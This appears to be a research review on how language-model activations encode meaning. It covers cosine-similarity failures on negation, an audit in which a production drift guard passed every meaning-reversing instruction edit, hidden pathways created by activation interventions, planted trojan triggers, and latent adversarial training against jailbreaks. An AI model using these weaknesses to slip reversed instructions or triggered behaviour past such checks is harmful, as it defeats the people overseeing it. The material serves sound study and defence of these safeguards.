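"The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni built about 2,000 such pairs and scored DeepSeek-V3's activations for them with the same neighbourhood measure they used for paraphrases. When they joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, the score was above 0.7 at every layer. When they averaged the token vectors instead, which removes most information about word order, the score stayed above 0.4. Two sentences can therefore be neighbours partly because they have the same grammar.

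The researchers then estimated a direction for each grammatical pattern by averaging the vectors of sentences that share it, and removed that direction from each sentence's vector. After this, the correct paraphrase ranked in the top three 90% of the time, up from 85%. They also estimated a direction for each sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations. Even in the central layers, the grammar and meaning directions together accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length, so most of what determines a distance remains unexplained.

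A paraphrase is easy to find among unrelated sentences. It is harder to pick out when a competing sentence has nearly the same words as the original but a different meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with triplets of an anchor sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that shares many of the anchor's words. A layer passes only if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

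$$d(a,p) < \min\{d(a,d),\; d(p,d)\}$$

In the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, word overlap caused errors at every depth. When token representations were averaged, performance often dipped in the middle of the network and recovered in the upper layers. The instruction-tuned versions improved faster than the pretrained ones after the midpoint, but they still failed often on SugarCrepe++, a benchmark whose distractors change an object, an attribute or a relation.

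The mid-depth dip seems to contradict the finding that the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3 are the most semantic. This is partly because the tests measure different things. A layer can place a sentence about rules nearer to its paraphrase than to sentences about foxes and inns, but nearer still to a copy with one crucial word changed. The choice of test can't fully explain the conflict, though, because Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip on standard classification and retrieval tasks, at about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers. The models differ too, and Gemma3-12B also dipped after its early peak in the paraphrase test. Developers therefore can't assume that the middle layers of a new model are the right place to measure meaning.

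Word overlap can also affect a model's predictions. Rizwan and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a method that changes a model's weights to rewrite one fact, and then tested the model on prompts about unrelated facts. Its top prediction changed for 56.6% of the prompts that shared wording with the edited one, compared with 49.3% of those that didn't. The difference is modest, and predictions changed often in both groups.

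Antonyms have long been a problem for distance measures because they occur in similar contexts. A person, a feeling or a day can be happy or sad. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 pairs for each of several relations from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The average cosine similarity was nearly the same for synonyms and antonyms in the middle layers of all three models. In Llama, a slight difference reappeared at the final layer.

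The models nevertheless represent the difference between synonyms and antonyms. Diera and Scherp put each word pair into a short sentence, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the activations. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a vector, to choose among synonymy, antonymy, two hierarchical relations and no relation. The probe correctly classified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs, using Llama's best layer for each relation.

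The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the cosine test left out the surrounding sentences, and some of the information may appear only when the model reads both words together. Still, the result shows that cosine's failure to reveal a distinction is no evidence that the model lacks it. Cosine combines all the coordinates in a fixed way, while a probe can learn to rely on the few directions that matter. Cosine is also the same whichever word comes first, so it can't capture that a beagle is a dog but a dog needn't be a beagle.

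Distances between near neighbours also vary from model to model. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, at their second-to-last layers. They ranked the distances between all pairs of texts in each model, then correlated the rankings for each pair of models. On ordinary web text, the correlation averaged about 0.53 across all distances but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Some of this drop may arise because small distances are hard to rank, but one model's nearest neighbours still poorly predict another's. Separation and coverage both depend on these short distances.

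The study also looked at groups of 50 sentences that all express the same proposition. Distances within such a group were as consistent across models (0.50) as distances between sentences with different meanings (0.48), so the distances between paraphrases can't be mere noise. They probably reflect wording and sentence structure, which vary within a group. Wu and Khosla note that equivalent texts don't have to be close together.

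They also gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions, to see which changes disturb the agreement:

| Change to one model's input | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation added or removed, as in "Nobody is riding" and "A person is riding" | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Word overlap alone can't explain this pattern, since scrambling a sentence keeps all its words, while paraphrasing changes some of them. Negation clearly moves the activations. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" changes the meaning just as much, but such swaps barely affected the correlation. All these figures measure agreement between two models, so they don't show how far apart a sentence and its negation are within one model.

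### Negation in sentence-embedding models

Contrastive training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Rizwan and colleagues also tested two sentence-embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, which is based on Gemma 3. Both were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did poorly when only an attribute such as colour or size changed, or when two things swapped roles.

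Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, examined negation in the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families of embedding models. In one example, people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. In eight of nine models, the first sentence had a higher cosine with its own negation than with this near-paraphrase. For bge-base, the two cosines were 0.96 and 0.88. In the ninth model, both were 0.95.

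This example is worse than average. Among pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1, the near-paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77.25% of the time. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher about half the time. The embedding models therefore score a negated sentence roughly as people rate a sentence on the same topic with an important detail changed.

The rating scale may reward that. Its description of the 0.6 level allows important information to differ and doesn't mention negation. A search engine needs this kind of similarity, because someone looking for evidence that a drug works also wants the studies that found it doesn't. Cao's remedy gives more weight to the coordinates that best distinguish paraphrases from negations in a set of examples, without changing the model. It improved performance on negation tasks, but Cao recommends the original weights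 for other tasks, because more weight on negation leaves less for topic.

### The similarity-gate audit

Some software decides whether two texts match by comparing the cosine similarity of their representations with a fixed threshold. Frias calls such checks similarity gates and argues that reversing an instruction usually takes fewer new words than restating it, because negation adds or swaps a word or two while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of them. Overlap can be measured by dividing the number of distinct tokens two texts share by the number that appear in either. In the audit's natural examples, this was about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal but only 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement. A score that depends on shared wording would therefore rank the reversal as the better match.

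The audited check of rewritten instructions was a drift guard in production use that raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning, and it flagged none, because the lowest cosine was 0.832. One edit replaced "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about the study drug, and its cosine was 0.9608.

The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it accepted everything. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of edit) stayed at or below 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Replacing "must" with "should" and changing a quantity were both harder to detect than negation.

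To separate meaning from wording, Frias built a set of test pairs that crosses the two. An invented example for "Withhold the drug from anyone who reports chest tightness" illustrates the design:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the drug from any person who reports chest tightness | If a patient's chest feels tight, don't give them the medicine |
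| Opposite decision | Administer the drug to anyone who reports chest tightness | Patients whose chests feel tight should still get the medicine |

The real set has 10 original texts for each of two tasks, and each text is paired with four variants, which makes 80 pairs. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to judge whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Frias ran nine configurations of seven embedding models on these pairs and reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from another. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

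| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similar against different wording, with the decision fixed | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same against opposite decision, with word overlap held level, all nine configurations | 0.440–0.815 |
| The same comparison for the drift guard's own configuration | 0.535 and 0.440 |
| Paraphrase against full reversal at matched high overlap, two strongest models | 0.79–0.90 |
| Differently worded paraphrase against similarly worded reversal | 0.000–0.040 |

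The last row shows what a developer would get by writing test cases in the natural way. Nearly every reversal scores higher than nearly every paraphrase, which makes embeddings look worse than chance at telling the two apart. Much of this comes from a mismatch in word overlap between the chosen pairs. When overlap was equal, the stronger models often ranked the paraphrase above the reversal, so they do represent some of the difference in meaning. The same mismatch misled Frias twice, and Frias had to withdraw two of the audit's main claims.

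If people really do reverse instructions with small edits and restate them with large ones, the natural pairing is still a realistic test of how a gate will perform, even though it is a poor test of what an embedding represents.

An AUROC of 0.90 also doesn't give a developer a usable threshold. Suppose a paraphrase scores 0.98 and a reversal 0.93 when the wording is similar, but 0.80 and 0.70 when the wording is different. The cosine ranks the paraphrase above the reversal in both cases, but any threshold that accepts the paraphrase at 0.80 also accepts the reversal at 0.93. In the audit, the best thresholds for similar and different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Frias tried five thresholds from real systems, between 0.30 and 0.95, on every configuration and both tasks. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and its median was 0.525.

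The audit is small, with only 10 pairs in each cell. As a result, most of the results for a single model and level of overlap are statistically compatible with chance, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons of paraphrase with reversal at matched high overlap are clearly better than chance. One language model generated the pairs, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end, a guard whose complete failure is well documented, so the audit can't establish how common such failures are.

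### What a cosine threshold can support

A high cosine similarity between sentence embeddings is good evidence that two texts share a topic and much of their wording. A low one suggests that the topic or the wording differs. This is enough for sorting documents by subject or finding near-copies, where occasionally matching two texts with opposite meanings does little harm, but not for detecting when one text reverses the meaning of another.

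A semantic cache stores answers and reuses one when a new question is close enough to an old one. A new question that differs from the old one only by a "not" or a dose may have a cosine well above the threshold, even though the stored answer is wrong for it. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a filter that drops a document as redundant if its cosine with another is at least 0.95. On Frias's pairs, a filter of this kind dropped the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the embedding model. An answer grader from LlamaIndex, a similar toolkit, accepts answers whose cosine with the reference answer is at least 0.8. It accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers. None of the four toolkit test suites that Frias examined contained two texts with similar wording but opposite decisions.

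Graders that compare texts token by token can fail in the same way. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing the contextual vectors of its tokens with those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on genuine summaries and on distractors that had high word overlap but weren't summaries. The distractor scored at least as high as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. With BARTScore, which uses a generative model's probabilities instead of distances, this happened in 20% of cases.

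In Frias's test of the deployed drift guard, the highest cosine was 0.9997 for an edit that broke the meaning and 0.993 for a faithful rewrite. A threshold strict enough to stop every harmful edit would therefore have stopped every faithful rewrite too. A lower threshold would let some harmful edits through, and cosine could not be used to identify them.

More elaborate repairs did no better on new text. Frias switched the guard to a stronger embedding model, but its balanced accuracy was 0.433 on pairs written in a separate session. A rule that combined cosine with word overlap reached 0.750 on one set of pairs and 0.533 on the separately written set. Frias also tried a model that reads both texts together and classifies whether one entails or contradicts the other, which is closer to the strict definition of paraphrase. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second.

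## What happens when activations are moved to places no text produces?

The texts compared so far all produce reachable states, which are activations that some prompt produces when the model runs normally. Safety methods that perturb activations usually create unreachable states, so researchers judge the altered activations by their effect on the model's behaviour.

### The perturbation experiment

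The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation $a$ at one layer, usually at the last token.
2. Choose a direction $d$ and how far to move.
3. Put the moved activation in place of $a$ and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how far a late-layer activation has shifted, or the KL divergence between the original next-token predictions and the new ones.

The simplest move adds a multiple of $d$ to $a$, which usually changes the vector's length as well as its direction. To keep the length fixed, many researchers rotate $a$ towards $d$ instead. If $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$, a rotation by the angle $\alpha$ gives

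$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

The Euclidean distance between $a$ and $a(\alpha)$ is $2\lVert a\rVert\sin(\alpha/2)$. A 10° rotation therefore moves an activation by 17% of its length, and a 40° rotation moves it by 68%.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated GPT-2 Small's activations in random directions just after the first layer. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a flat region they called an activation plateau. Artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. The comparison matters because any smooth network would show some flatness, since KL starts with a slope of zero.

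Another version of the experiment moves the last token's activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). Typically, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, changed sharply, and then settled near the second's. The change was sharper in larger models and later in training. In models with random initial weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so the plateaus at either end develop during training.

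Janiak and colleagues suggest that plateaus correspond to distinctions in meaning, but their direct evidence is six hand-written pairs of prompts. The output jumped between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". It changed almost linearly between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which they take to mean that both prompts lie in one region. However, the two house prompts differ mainly in which words can come next. Each curve is also scaled by its own total change, so a straight line doesn't show that the total change was small. The results fit sameness of next-token behaviour better than sameness of meaning.

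Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus* that, in GPT-2 Large, each layer between the changed activation and the measurement made the plateau flatter and its edge sharper. Holding the feedforward outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed circles of vectors through several layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured which parts of each circle the layers stretched or compressed. On a circle containing two real activations, each activation lay in a compressed region, with a stretched barrier between them. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally shared a single region. The height of the barrier distinguished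 real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. Matching the mean and covariance of real activations is therefore not enough to make a synthetic vector behave like a real one.

As synthetic vectors passed through more layers, their lengths began to grow at rates closer to those of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual states towards natural regions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they also found that activations from refusals and compliant responses fell into different regions. A safety method's perturbation ball should ideally stay on one side of the boundary between them.

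### Some directions leave the plateau sooner

The early GPT-2 work compared moves towards several kinds of target. Some of the targets came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, combined these directions into synthetic activations. They then moved real activations towards each type of target and recorded where a late-layer activation changed fastest:

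| Target | Mean distance moved at the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, matching how often SAE directions are active and the angles between them | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, matching only how often they are active | 24.8 |
| Random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations | 26.2 |

Real and random targets were both about 40 away from the starting point on average, so the output typically changed fastest about halfway to a real target. The synthetic activations resembled real ones when used as targets, but had weaker plateaus when used as starting points.

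The comparison between real and random targets is flawed because moving an activation towards any target also subtracts part of the original activation, which can itself have a large effect. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this by moving activations along the difference between two other activations. At layer 6, where two real activations are 81.59 apart on average, the difference between real and random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim later reported less confidence in the original result.

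In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give better evidence that direction matters. They used norm-matched rotation, which excludes the part of a direction that lies along the original activation. They rotated last-token activations at layer 2 and measured the shift at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web-text prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this shift exceeds a threshold.

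The main candidates for meaningful directions were contrastive directions, each the difference between mean activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Other candidates came from an SAE and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large downstream effects. The controls were random directions, differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

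For each pair of directions, they measured the plateau-breaking angle for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two. An angle $\varphi$ describes the mixture, from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). Writing $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_\varphi$ for the sines of the three plateau-breaking angles, they fitted an exponent $p$ such that

$$\frac{1}{s_\varphi^{\,p}}=\frac{\cos^p\varphi}{s_1^{\,p}}+\frac{\sin^p\varphi}{s_2^{\,p}}$$

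If $p$ is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, after adjusting for their different sensitivities. If $p$ is higher, the model responds more to the pure directions than to mixtures. When the model is equally sensitive to both pure directions, the sine of the angle needed to break the plateau is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large for an equal mixture as for either pure direction.

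| Directions | Median $p$ | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random, and differences between random pairs | 2.02 | Under 1% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | None |

The contrastive result held in all six models Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested, from Qwen3-1.7B to Gemma-2-9B. It fits a theory that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, and so must respond to real concepts while suppressing interference from overlapping ones. The researchers accept that plateaus might instead reflect some other kind of learned robustness. In a toy network whose meaningful directions they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated away from those directions. The values in language models may therefore be low because the candidate directions are only approximate.

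The 5% penalty on mixtures matters much less for choosing a radius than the differences between directions. The most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive, measured by KL. A single threshold for all directions did not work because some never reached it and others crossed it after a very small rotation, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each pair.

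### Equal distances, unequal effects

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is never exact, so substituting it for the original is another way of moving the activation. In early 2024, Wes Gurnee found that this changed GPT-2's predictions more than a random move of the same length did. In the residual stream, the KL divergence from the original predictions was about 2 to 4.5 times as large. Training had rewarded the SAEs for small Euclidean errors, but the errors that remained seemed to lie in directions that harm predictions unusually badly.

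Lee and Heimersheim attributed much of the puzzle to Gurnee's choice of random moves, which were equally likely to go in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they used random moves with the same covariance as real activations, the KL was generally close to that of the SAE errors, though the match varied by layer. This suggests that SAE errors seemed unusually harmful because they were compared with unusually mild noise. The errors do have structure, however. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector.

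Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs' reconstructions tend to be farther from the original activation but change the predictions little. As the researchers moved the activation further in the same direction, the KL divergence stayed low until a distance of about 50, where it rose abruptly. So a small Euclidean error is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to behave the same way.

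Changing an activation's direction also has a different effect from changing its length. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) set aside the direction of the predicted token and the few directions in which prompts differed most, then altered the remaining component early in ten instruction-tuned models. Scrambling this component's direction while keeping its length gave a mean KL divergence of 2.846 nats, compared with 0.047 for halving its length. When the models generated text, 6.1% of outputs were unchanged after scrambling and 38.8% after halving. Most of the changed outputs were still coherent, so coherent text does not show that a model is in a natural state.

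The 60-fold difference in KL overstates the role of direction. A random scramble moves a component by about 1.4 times its length, while halving it moves it by only half its length. Since KL grows roughly with the square of distance for small moves, the longer move alone might account for a factor of about eight.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, removed this mismatch by giving rotations and scalings the same Euclidean length. They altered all token positions in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where activations typically have lengths of 15 to 25, and measured the rise in prediction loss:

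| Distance moved at each layer | Rise from scaling | Rise from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

On a test of subject–verb agreement, by contrast, scaling did more harm than rotation. At a distance of 5, scaling reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9%. So which move does more harm depends on the behaviour being tested. It also depends on the architecture, because the pattern differed in models that use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm.

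Later layers can magnify a change or shrink it. In Vardhan and Teja's experiment, the rotations that moved activations a distance of 5 led to a displacement of about 124 by the final layer. Guda rotated a small, prediction-related component by about 100° early in the network, and in seven models it was back within 2° of its original direction by the second-to-last layer.

### Hidden pathways

A perturbed model can also give the expected answer through a computation it never uses on real text. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an altered activation divergent if no natural input of the intended class produces it. They found that three common ways of altering activations, including adding a difference of means, shift them away from the natural distribution.

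Moving activations to places no text produces can be harmless. If $f(x+v)=f(x)$ for every relevant activation $x$, where $f$ stands for the later layers, then adding $v$ has no effect on the output. The change is then harmless for claims about the output, but it could still invalidate a claim about how an individual layer works, because the layers may compute the same output differently.

Harmful divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after an intervention. Their example is a small circuit with inputs $h_1$ to $h_4$ and three units:

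$$u_1=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The circuit assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Subtracting the mean of the B inputs from the mean of the A inputs gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a B should turn it into an A.

| State | Vector | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
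| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted states count as A. The first does so only through $u_3$, which no natural input activates, while the second does so through $u_1$, which natural A inputs also use. Both are 0.87 from their nearest natural state, so we can't tell from distance which one uses the hidden pathway.

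Hidden pathways can also cause dormant changes, which affect behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context input to the circuit. The circuit still classifies the first shifted state as A when the context value is below 0.75, but as C above that. It never classifies natural inputs as C when the context value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only low values would wrongly conclude that the shifted state behaves like an A.

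As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose training the intervention to stay close to natural activations. They add a penalty based on the altered activation $\hat h$ and the average $h_{CL}$ of natural activations that have the intended properties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL})$$

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making the intervention less accurate. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. An average can also be a poor target. In their small circuit, the average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the units and so doesn't count as A.

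In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can detect hidden pathways in language models. In four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then altered activations to change the model's answer, and switched the pathways off to see which of the successful changes depended on them. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation identified the changes that did with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance, because the altered activations that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural ones. On a subject–verb agreement task, the AUROC was never above 0.62.

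Their alternative limits the activity of later neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The method worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when the neurons each stayed within range and only their combination was unusual.

Changes found by optimisation were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search, which is trained to find which part of an activation to swap between prompts. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B,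 the figure was about 30% for a restricted version of the search on the agreement task.

### How large a radius does separation allow?

Separation holds throughout a perturbation ball only if behaviour stays the same even in the most sensitive direction, and random noise barely moves an activation in that direction. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, along any given direction. A random rotation of 40° therefore moves an activation about as far along that direction as a rotation of just over 1° directly towards it. A model can have a wide plateau under random noise and still change its answer after a small move in a sensitive direction, which is the kind of move an optimiser searches for.

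Within a plateau, separation can hold locally in the same-behaviour sense. But the distance to the plateau's edge depends on the direction, the layer and the prompt, so no single radius works for every case, and a median over many prompts can hide prompts whose plateaus end after a short move. The local output-based distance derived earlier varies with direction, but it is accurate only for small moves, so it can't show where a plateau ends.

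## What does latent adversarial training assume about nearby activations?

In latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for small changes to a model's activations that make it misbehave. The developer then adjusts the weights until the model behaves well despite these changes. Developers hope this will also protect the model against harmful inputs that nobody thought to test.

### From unwritable inputs to altered activations

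Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs on which a model fails and then trains the model on them, so it can't use inputs that nobody can write. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No adversary could construct that input during training, but it might appear after deployment.

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger described a way to relax the adversary's task. The adversary describes a class of inputs, such as "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", instead of writing a specific input. Hubinger's penalty is the probability that such an input occurs in deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Including the first probability keeps the adversary from penalising the model for far-fetched situations.

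Later work let the adversary change activations directly. If some internal feature triggers misbehavior, the adversary may be able to activate it without factoring anything. But an adversary with unlimited access can make any model fail, for example by pushing the last layer towards a forbidden word. Researchers therefore restrict the change, usually to a perturbation ball around the real activation. The ball's radius serves the purpose that probability of occurrence served in Hubinger's penalty. Researchers now defend against a change because it is near a real activation, although nobody has estimated how likely any input is to cause it.

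### The training objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn, and test the idea on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Let $f$ be the layers below the point of attack, $g$ the layers above it, $\theta$ the weights of both, and $\mathcal L$ the loss, which is high when the output differs from the desired response $y_i$:

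$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner loop holds the weights fixed and takes gradient steps on the perturbation $\delta_i$ to raise the loss, moving $\delta_i$ back into the ball whenever it leaves. The outer loop then holds the perturbation fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The desired response $y_i$ suits the original input $x_i$, so the method needs separation in the task-status sense.

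This untargeted form needs no example of the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted form, in which the optimiser makes a particular harmful response more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to input embeddings, which researchers call continuous adversarial training. If $h$ stands for the vectors under attack, targeted training alternates between two steps:

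$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\log p(y_{\text{harm}}\mid h+\delta)$$

$$\min_\theta\;\big[\log p(y_{\text{harm}}\mid h+\delta^*)-\log p(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid h+\delta^*)\big]$$

Developers usually add a term for ordinary conversations, so that the model stays useful.

Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trial and error, settling on layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. A ball in such an early layer is more likely to contain texts with similar wording than texts with similar meaning. They also tried several radii and report that a perturbation's size is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. Rescaling each neuron by its typical variation before measuring distance made no clear difference.

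### The safety argument in three premises

Casper and colleagues aren't trying to stop an attacker who can edit activations. They want to prevent failures on inputs that developers didn't foresee. To get from the ball to those inputs, the argument needs three premises:

1. After training, the model behaves well throughout the balls around its training activations.
2. An unforeseen input that would have caused a failure produces activations inside one of those balls.
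3. The response that the developer enforced in that ball is also right for the unforeseen input.

The inner loop provides only limited evidence that the model behaves well throughout the ball, because a gradient search visits a few points and can miss bad ones. The worst points also move as the weights change. *MIXAT* (2025), which combines embedding perturbations with rewritten prompts, compared training on newly generated attacks with training on attacks prepared against the model before adversarial training. The share of harmful requests on which at least one test attack succeeded was 12.5% with new attacks and 25% with prepared ones for Zephyr-7B, and 25% and 52.5% respectively for Llama3-8B.

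Latent adversarial training assumes that the ball covers the activations unforeseen inputs will produce. Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every latent state. They consider this an advantage because the adversary can reach a failure without finding an input that triggers it. This helps only if the altered states make the model fail in the same way that real inputs would. To keep the search relevant, they clip the altered values to the range seen in the current batch, but a vector within that range won't necessarily behave like a real activation. Optimised changes can also work through hidden pathways, so a model might learn to resist failures that no text could cause and remain vulnerable to one that some text does cause.

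Casper and colleagues also describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks. In optimisation, a relaxation allows everything the original problem allowed, and more. Unlimited changes to a layer's activations meet that definition, at least for prompts of equal length, but changes confined to a ball around the original activations don't, because most other prompts produce activations outside it.

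A ball around a 12-token prompt consists of sequences of 12 vectors. An attack that appends 20 tokens produces 32 vectors, so it is outside the ball at any radius. The ball can cover such an attack only in the sense that some change inside it affects the later layers in the same way as the longer prompt. Measuring distance cannot establish this, because it is a claim about behaviour.

Experiments with trojans, hidden triggers that a developer or attacker has planted, show how uncertain coverage is. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to output nonsense strings when it read certain keywords, then applied latent training on 10,000 desirable examples without those keywords. If the balls had covered the triggered states, the trojans should have weakened. Latent training removed the same trojans better than embedding training did on one dataset, but worse on another. In some configurations,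 further training with either adversarial or random perturbations made the trojans stronger. The experiments didn't include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### Does safety training need sameness of meaning?

The assumption that the enforced response is right throughout the ball also looks fragile. A ball around a request for help killing a person might contain a request for help killing a frozen computer program, and training would then teach the model to refuse both.

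Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that safety training doesn't need the altered prompt to keep its meaning, because a language model should avoid harmful output "regardless of which prompt happens to elicit it". An image classifier, by contrast, has to keep calling a cat a cat when someone alters the picture slightly.

This is a good defence of half of the targeted objective. The optimiser searches for states in which the model is likely to output harmful text, such as instructions for a bomb. The model shouldn't produce those instructions, whatever the state means. The embedding of the question about the frozen program wouldn't make such instructions likely, so the objective wouldn't steer the optimiser towards it.

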